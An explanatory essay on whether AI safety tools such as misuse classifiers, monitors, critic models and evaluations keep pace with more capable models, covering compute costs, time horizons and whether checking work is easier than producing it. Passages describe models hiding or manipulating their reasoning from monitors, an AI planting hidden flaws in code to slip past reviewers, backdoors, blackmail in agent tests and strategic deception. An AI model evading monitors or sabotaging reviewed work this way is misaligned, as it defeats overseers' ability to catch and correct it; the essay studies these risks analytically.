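# Whether safety tools scale as fast as the AI systems they are meant to secure

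## What it means for safety tools to keep pace

AI safety tools are the methods developers use to understand, train, filter and test an AI system so that it does less harm. Many of these tools are themselves AI models that use the same chips and research as the systems they guard, so one might expect them to improve at the same rate. Developers say they must. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of its September 2026 release, that work on safety "needs to advance at the same pace as AI capabilities".

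*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screened a chatbot at Anthropic. One read what the user typed, and the other read the answer as it came out and could cut it off. The team made the first version by retraining Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it guarded. They set it to catch as much as possible, and it refused about 44% of the chatbot's traffic. They built the next version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. That pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The smaller size explains the saving in cost, but the fall in refusals had other causes, including a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and a narrower subject (chemical weapons only).

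By January 2026, both the chatbot and its classifier had changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system guarding Claude Opus 4. The researchers first tried a single classifier that read question and answer together, which let fewer attacks through than the older pair but used about 50% more compute. They then added a first check that used very little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges on for more intensive screening, which cut the system's compute use more than 40-fold. Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026 with another new set of classifiers.

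Somebody has to decide how large each new classifier should be. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more attacks, but a larger classifier also adds more computation to every conversation. Suppose the next chatbot takes ten times as much computation to run. If its classifier also needs ten times as much, safety will take the same share of the computing budget, but if the classifier needs a hundred times as much, safety will soon take most of it.

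### What goes in and what comes out

Classifiers are one kind of safety tool among several, and the same worry about size and cost applies to the rest.

Interpretability methods take the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input and produce a description of what those numbers represent, such as a list of active concepts or a sentence in plain English.

A reward model takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs a score that predicts how a person or an expert would judge the answer. Developers then train another model to write answers that score well.

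A misuse classifier takes a user's request, the model's answer, or both, and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. The system blocks or reroutes anything above a threshold.

Detectors of generated content score how likely it is that an AI made a given text, image, recording or video. Some look for unintended traces that models leave, and others look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the generating model is built to add.

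An evaluation tests a whole model by giving it a set of tasks or having a team of people try to make it misbehave. The result is a score or a report on what the model can do and tends to do. The graders may be people or other AI models.

One release can involve nearly all of these kinds of safety tools. The Fable 5.1 announcement mentions every kind except reward models, which are used earlier, during training.

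### Compute, power laws and activations

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. By a common approximation, training takes six FLOPs per parameter for each token of training text, and running takes two FLOPs per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, once. Each 500-token answer takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOPs. If a classifier with 10 billion parameters reads that answer, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ × 500 = 10¹³ FLOPs. A safety tool's overhead is its compute as a share of the compute used to run the model it guards, so the classifier's overhead is 10%.

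Many trends in AI roughly follow a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For example, if a classifier's share of missed attacks is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is its training compute, then ten times the compute multiplies the misses by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which removes only about a fifth of them. Halving the misses takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the compute. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and researchers often fit one to small models and extend the line to large ones. They call the fitted formula a scaling law. A power law can also relate the compute a safety tool needs to the compute of the model it guards, and its exponent is then called a cost exponent.

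Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. A large model produces thousands of them per token at each layer. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With three activations of 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, and a constant of −1.0, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. The sigmoid function converts this sum into a probability of 0.88 that the exchange is harmful.

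Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as their first check. It adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the guarded model has already produced. Reading 10,000 activations takes about 20,000 operations per token, compared with 200 billion for the 100-billion-parameter model above.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Suppose a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 10% screens a million chatbot conversations, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the conversations it flags are harmful. If its false positive rate were 0.05%, it would flag about 500 harmless conversations, and about 15% of the conversations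 it flagged would be harmful.

This is why developers tend to cap false positives first and then catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on a public set of ordinary multi-turn conversations. They set looser caps on two harder sets.

False negatives are harder to count, since nobody normally looks at what a filter lets through. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, includes a rare direct measurement. The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations before the larger Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. To check the filter, they ran both models on the same 5,000 conversations. The small model would have discarded 11.7% of those that the large model classified as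 having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers counted the large model's classifications as correct, but it presumably misses some cases too.

Unlike the two error rates, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the developer puts the threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

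A tool can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a detector that ranks 1% of harmless messages above every harmful one, and gets all other pairs right, has an AUROC of 0.99. But at a false positive rate of 0.5% it catches no harmful messages, because the top of its ranking contains only harmless ones.

### Time horizon

Judging whether safety tools keep pace also requires a measure of how capable the guarded models are. The most widely used is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model's success rate on tasks of that length is 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks that took from a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script) to eight hours or more (rewriting a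 trading simulator to run much faster). They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time and found where it crosses 50%. A model that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that an AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

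### Effectiveness, relative cost and delay

When people ask whether a safety tool "scales", they may be asking whether it still works on a newer model, how much it costs relative to that model, or how long after the model's release it is ready. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

METR's test is an example of lost effectiveness. Since May 2026, its page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The models had become too capable for it. A tool can also fall short because its job has grown, even if it still does its original job as well as before. Anthropic's classifiers used to block a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because the model could do more real scientific work and might help well-resourced attackers with risky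 research. The new classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry.

A safety tool can become more expensive while its cost falls relative to that of the model it protects. A classifier that adds 20% to the cost of running today's model would add only 2% to the cost of running a model ten times as expensive. A developer could make the classifier five times larger and still halve the overhead to 10%. Evaluations have no such natural baseline, because developers pay for them per model rather than per conversation, but they are also getting more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, the head of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would have required buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

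METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Even an accurate evaluation doesn't help a developer if it takes two weeks and the developer allows only four days for it.

Developers can also trade one of the three against another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of the Fable 5 class only to selected partners, pending better safeguards. It released Fable 5 to everyone in June, with classifiers that sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by a further "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over the summer the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and on 7 August it reported that about 85% fewer biology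 questions were going to the weaker model. The safeguards were therefore two months late in leaving harmless biology questions alone, but they seem to have been ready in time to stop misuse. More than 1,000 hours of paid attacks on the cybersecurity classifiers before launch produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

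### Two expectations, and the speed of the models

One expectation is symmetric scaling, in which safety tools gain about as much from compute and capability as the models they secure, so both improve together. The rival expectation is that as models grow stronger, the difficulty of judging their work will grow faster than the tools for judging it improve. Safety would then either take a growing share of the effort or fall behind.

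AI models' abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

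AI is also speeding up its own development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that progress is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

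Release dates are public, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, which makes Fable 5.2 the third Fable model in five months. The repaired biology classifier for Fable 5 arrived in August, and Fable 5 had a successor by September.

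## How progress in AI improves the tools that guard it

The companies that build the strongest models have long argued that they need those models to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on "frontier" models (the most capable ones at a given time) as a major reason the company exists. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar case that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, which symmetric scaling would not achieve because it keeps the ratio constant.

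Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the race to build advanced AI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that capabilities were "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue what people intend. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that the gap is growing, because capabilities improve exponentially or faster while progress in safety is "linear or constant".

By 2026 the developers had moved closer to their critics' views. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still described progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". But he warned that alignment might not outpace general intelligence by enough, and he thought no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman said in an interview the same month, for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that developers were "sailing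 in unknown waters".

Progress in AI could help safety in four ways. New models make better tools, existing abilities get cheaper to run, AI can do some of the safety research, and new models let researchers study some dangers that they couldn't study until a model showed them. Each depends on conditions that may not hold.

### Tools built from newer models

A classifier or reward model built from a language model starts with whatever that model learned in training. If a newer model knows more chemistry, a classifier built from it should recognise dangerous requests that a classifier built from an older model would miss. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to ethics, arguing that language models learn a lot about human values from their training text and that larger models should learn them more accurately. Some safety methods may not work at all with weak models. Anthropic's examples were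 Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and grades answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge decide.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI made it a principle to look for methods that "become more effective as models become more capable". It had found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's answers, and it had used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI believes greater intelligence can help align even superintelligent systems, but admits that this is "not yet proven".

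Developers have to rebuild a tool from the newer model and test it again before the tool benefits, which takes time. The new tool may also share the weaknesses of the model it guards. If a chatbot fails to detect a disguised request, a classifier built from the same model may well miss it too.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with training compute. This is to be expected if safety tools inherit knowledge from better models. But it also makes ordinary capability gains easy to mistake for safety gains, and a developer can present them that way even if the problems that don't shrink with capability are as bad as before.

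Later advances in AI sometimes weaken a safety tool that earlier ones improved. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and OpenAI monitors this text for signs of bad intentions. It tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Advances in reasoning made this monitoring possible, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

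### Cheaper monitors

A developer can build a monitor from a cheap model that matches the best models of a year or two ago, instead of using its newest model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measures how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each one at different dates.

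The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 per question.

The price of reaching a given score fell faster for mathematics (16 to 19-fold per year) than for games (7 to 10-fold). When a score first becomes possible, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold per year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. One possible reason is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The slower rate is probably more relevant to cheap monitors, since they use abilities that have been around for a while.

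Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls from 3.23-fold, on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, to 1,000-fold. OpenAI called 40-fold "a reasonable estimate" in *AI progress and recommendations*. The table below applies four of these rates to the pair of 2025 classifiers that added 23.7% to the cost of running a chatbot, assuming that the chatbot's own running cost stays the same.

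| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in price | Overhead after one year | Overhead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, cited in *The Price of Progress* | 3.23-fold | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old abilities | 4.7-fold | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI | 40-fold | 0.6% | 0.015% |

Even if prices fall at the slowest rate, a monitor of fixed ability becomes cheap within two years. The exact figures are less reliable, because an exam score is only a rough guide to how well a model catches attacks, and prices also depend on the profit or loss the seller accepts.

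The bigger problem is that a monitor of fixed ability may not be good enough for long. Suppose each year's best model costs about as much to run as the last one did, and matching last year's best model costs one-thirteenth of what it did a year ago. A monitor that stays one year behind the model it guards then costs about 7.7% as much to run. Both improve each year, but that percentage stays the same.

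More generally, a monitor that is *g* years behind costs 13^(−*g*) of the guarded model's price. The overhead is 0.6% if the monitor can be two years behind and 28% if it has to be within six months. A monitor as capable as the guarded model costs as much as that model. So falling prices make monitoring cheaper over time only if monitors can safely fall further behind. That depends partly on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it.

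### AI that does safety research

In 2023, Altman planned to use AI first to help people evaluate and monitor complex models, and later to come up with new alignment ideas. Developers have since handed much of their research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which was speeding up its work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but did not prioritise this, partly because automated alignment research was more urgent.

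AI also speeds up capability research, perhaps more than it speeds up safety research. According to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Researchers can answer many capability questions by trying a new training method and checking whether the model scores higher. It is much harder to tell whether a model will behave honestly in situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI similarly described safety as "harder to measure, and thus harder to be optimized" than capabilities such as solving mathematics problems.

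How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the share of the work it can take over. Suppose AI does its part ten times as fast as people did. If it takes over 90% of capability research, that research takes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If it takes over only 60% of safety research, that research takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how AI could more than double the speed of safety research and still leave it further behind capability research.

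### Dangers that appear only in stronger models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. For example, researchers can't easily test whether a monitor would catch a model trying to evade it if their models are too weak to try.

This is the least reassuring of the four ways in which progress might help, because if researchers can start work on a problem only when a model shows it, the danger will exist before the remedy does. Anthropic suggested a partial workaround, which was to deliberately train dangerous tendencies such as deception into small models. Researchers could then study these tendencies in models too weak to do much harm, measure how they change with model size, and perhaps predict when they would appear in larger models.

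*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that stronger models may matter less than this suggests. Researchers will want to run many experiments, and these are cheaper on smaller models. Much of future safety research may therefore use models about as capable as those that existed when the essay appeared, at a much lower cost than today. Falling prices would then help safety research as well as monitoring.

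### What 521 pieces of safety research needed

In 2026 a researcher tested these competing views on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025 and listed in three yearly reviews of the field. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how much each contribution's central result depended on frontier models, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each one, it received the text, the publication date, the models used and information about the strongest model available at the time. It classed 44 contributions as having too little evidence to rate, which left 477.

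| Score | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | A mathematical definition of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama-2-7B and two other non-frontier models | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | Tests in which AI agents resorted to blackmail | 32.9% |
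| 4 | The result required a frontier model | A method that trained o1 to reason about safety rules before answering | 2.7% |

Of the 477 contributions, 64.4% did not need a frontier model, and only 13 depended on one. Many more used frontier models, but their main results could have been established without them.

Scores differed widely between subfields. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Evaluations and benchmarks was the only subfield with a median score of 3, and 62.5% of its contributions scored 3. Control and monitoring, which includes methods for supervising models that developers don't trust, had the largest share of frontier-dependent work, at only 8.9%.

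Highly cited contributions depended more on strong models. Among the most-cited quarter, 47.9% scored 3 and 7.3% scored 4. Contributions with authors at frontier labs also scored higher than the rest, although 47.3% of them scored 1 or 2.

The ratings are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed with the AI on five. The other five differed by one point, and the AI scored four of those higher, so the 32.9% figure may be too high. Neither the researcher nor the AI gave any of the ten a score of 4, so this check provides little evidence of how well the AI recognised frontier-dependent work. In a separate test on 100 papers, only 5% received a score of 4, even under instructions that favoured frontier dependence.

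The study is good evidence against the idea that safety researchers generally have to wait for the next frontier model. It can't show how much safety research would have happened if capabilities had advanced more slowly. Even Llama-2-7B, which was well below the frontier by 2024, came out of years of capability research. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, around the time capable chat models became common, and has barely changed since. This suggests that one big advance changed what researchers could do, and that later advances mattered less.

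The choice of research topics may also affect the results, because researchers without access to frontier models tend to pick questions they can answer without them. The study could not include unpublished work inside the labs, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest. It also counted publications rather than measuring whether the resulting tools keep up with new models.

### The share of resources that goes to safety

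Safety and capability research may use the same chips and discoveries, but they will grow equally fast only if each keeps a steady share of the resources and gets the same return on them.

Figures on these shares are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers AI's part in research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

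Data from one week at one company can't show the trend. The 6% figure also depends on what the company counts as safety work, since work on safety often improves capabilities too. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began as safety research and became essential to making useful chatbots. The 6% presumably excludes the classifiers that screen customers' conversations, because they are part of running the product. The three measures do not include the share of staff who work on safety.

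Anthropic's 6% is low compared with some pledges and proposals. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

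OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of only the compute secured by 2023. Epoch AI estimated in You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, OpenAI would have 27 times as much after three years, so 20% of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of the 2026 amount.

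A steady share of a growing budget buys more every year. Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If safety's share of that spending stayed the same, its budget would quadruple each year along with the total. If its share halved each year, its budget would still double, so a company can truthfully report rapid growth in safety spending while safety falls behind.

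Raising safety's share of compute means taking compute from customers or from capability research. Gan's economic model starts with 50% of a lab's compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts that chance to 51%, but customers receive 11.5% less service during the period of rapid progress than they otherwise would have. The 75% is an assumption, and the benefit depends on how much safety knowledge the extra compute produces.

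The return on compute matters as much as safety's share of it. Suppose that progress in each field is proportional to a power of the compute spent on it, and that total compute quadruples every year. If the exponent is 0.5 for both fields, progress in both doubles each year. If the exponent is only 0.3 for safety, safety progress grows by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. To double as well, safety would need about ten times as much compute as the year before, so its share would have to rise from 6% to 15% after one year and 38% after two.

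Gan's model assumes, more pessimistically, that the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. If that share stays constant, safety learning doesn't speed up as total compute grows, while capability research keeps accelerating. There seems to be no good estimate of the return on compute for safety research as a whole. The four mechanisms give good reason to expect safety tools to improve as AI does, but nobody has shown that safety research has the return on compute it would need for them to improve equally.

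## Whether checking work is easier than producing it

A person or a cheap older model can supervise a much stronger one only if checking work takes much less skill than producing it.

### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, probably including alignment research. Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, wanted AI to do most of that research while people focused on judging it. When the work became too hard for people to judge alone, they would train AI assistants to help, and then more assistants to help judge the first ones. As long as evaluation stays easier, a person with an assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that produces the work. Leike expected this to last long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

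His formal example is NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. In one of them, 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" and must find values of the variables that satisfy every clause. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations. Checking one combination against 400 clauses takes at most 1,200 lookups. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

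This analogy is limited because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that most problems are like that. And although a working combination proves that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, nobody knows how to give a short proof of unsolvability for every puzzle that has no solution. Similarly, one crash proves that a program has a bug, but showing that it has no bugs takes more than a single run. Safety checks often have to show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal in a model.

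Leike also gave everyday examples. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. His most relevant example is academic research. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of accurate reviewing than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree and both be wrong.

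The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), explained in more detail which tasks are easy to check. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests.

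Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. That fits Pachocki's observation that training improves easily measured skills fastest. This is a problem for safety because staying honest when nobody is watching has almost none of the five properties.

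### Objections and replies

John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) disputes the everyday evidence that checking work is easier than producing it. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects that if he researched almost any object in his house closely, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He doesn't notice these flaws when he buys the object, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix them. For example, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle, but his neck doesn't hurt until later, and even then he takes a while to work out why.

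Readers replied that checking work can be hard and still be easier than producing it. Someone who overlooks a flaw in a chair would probably have even more trouble building a better one, so buying a chair still makes sense. But a buyer can live with a bad chair. Wentworth answered that people can't safely leave an AI system's alignment to others if their survival depends on even one hard-to-verify property of that system. His examples include whether the system deceives people strategically and whether it builds another AI. People can leave a dangerous system switched off, so a check has to be good enough in absolute terms, however hard the system would have been to build.

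A more hopeful reply is that developers don't need to catch every kind of deception. If they catch the simple kinds, they learn that their training method produces deceptive models and can stop using it. This works only if simple deception appears before sophisticated deception does harm, and if developers then stop using the method.

Wentworth's other main objection is that people who delegate work often don't know what to look for. A client who receives a large program from a contractor has to know what he wanted before he can tell whether he got it, and describing that precisely may take as much work as writing the program. The usual reply is that the checker can have help. Finding a security hole in thousands of lines of code is hard, but confirming it is much easier once somebody has pointed to the line and explained the attack. An AI critic could provide this help if it can put the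 problem into words.

Checking is hardest when somebody has designed the work to pass the check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will. A checker can avoid most of this problem by accepting only programs that obviously stop and sending back the rest. Leike similarly proposed throwing away AI-written code that relies on a claim the AI can't support, even if the code might have worked. Developers lose some good work this way.

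This policy still fails against work that looks obviously fine but isn't. Leike acknowledged that such work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. Reviewers also can't safely test code by running it if it might be malicious. Leike thought rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

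How much this matters depends on what reviewers do when they find a flaw. Suppose they have a 90% chance of catching each hidden flaw, independently of the others. If an AI plants 20 flaws, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But they also catch about 18, which should lead them to reject the whole program and investigate the AI. If they merely fix those 18 and carry on, the AI has probably succeeded. An AI that plants only one flaw succeeds 10% of the time. Those are poor odds for the AI if getting caught means being shut down, but 10% is still too high if the AI could do great harm.

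### Can models explain the flaws they detect?

AI critics must be able to detect that an answer is flawed and explain what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by comparing how well models generate an answer, judge whether an answer has flaws (discrimination) and describe a flaw (critiquing).

To put all three on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question. The generator's score is the quality of an answer with no selection. The discriminator's score is the quality of the answer that the model estimates is less likely to contain a flaw. For the critic's score, the model writes a critique of each answer, people judge how serious the criticisms are, and the researchers use the quality of the answer with the less serious ones.

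One way to measure quality is to count how often the chosen answer beats the first of the two, with half a win when the first is chosen. Choosing at random scores 50%. Perfect choice scores 75%, because the first answer is the better one half the time, and choosing it earns only half a win. If the discriminator scores 62% and the critic 58%, the gap suggests that the model detects some flaws it doesn't explain.

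In the experiment, the discriminator outperformed the critic on summaries of short texts, and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest of five models to the strongest. The discriminator also did better on 3-SAT puzzles, but the critic did better on addition and on a reading-comprehension test. Leike called the gap on summaries "surprisingly small", but he worried that it didn't shrink as models grew.

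Other results supported symmetric scaling. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. However, the summaries weren't especially hard to check. People also agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied critiques to computer code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then compared and rated critiques of the edited code, and the team used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write better critiques. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they could easily tell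 whether a critique identified them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The team estimated that a larger ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much training compute to match CriticGPT's detection of inserted bugs. If that rough extrapolation is right, training a model specifically to check can make up for a large disadvantage in size.

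CriticGPT's main weakness was false alarms, which it raised more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewing the answer with its help substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Even so, it shows that human approval alone was letting serious errors into the training data.

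Both studies are now dated. CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and couldn't follow a problem across files, which reviewers of today's coding agents have to do. A later study by Yefan Zhou, Austin Xu and colleagues, summarised in a post on OKX, found that a checker's job gets harder as the model it checks improves, because strong models produce elegant but wrong solutions rather than the obvious mistakes weak models make. In some fields a larger checker helped little, and GPT-4o was sometimes only slightly better as a checker than smaller models. But a weak model with a checker could match a strong model without one. This suggests that checking remains valuable, but making the checker bigger isn't always enough to keep up with better models.

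### Mathematics, where a machine can check

Mathematics offers the best case for checking. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes its small "kernel", the part of the program that people have to trust. The kernel applies the same rules whether a student, a professor or an AI wrote the proof. Longer proofs take longer to check, but the kernel doesn't have to improve as AI produces cleverer ones.

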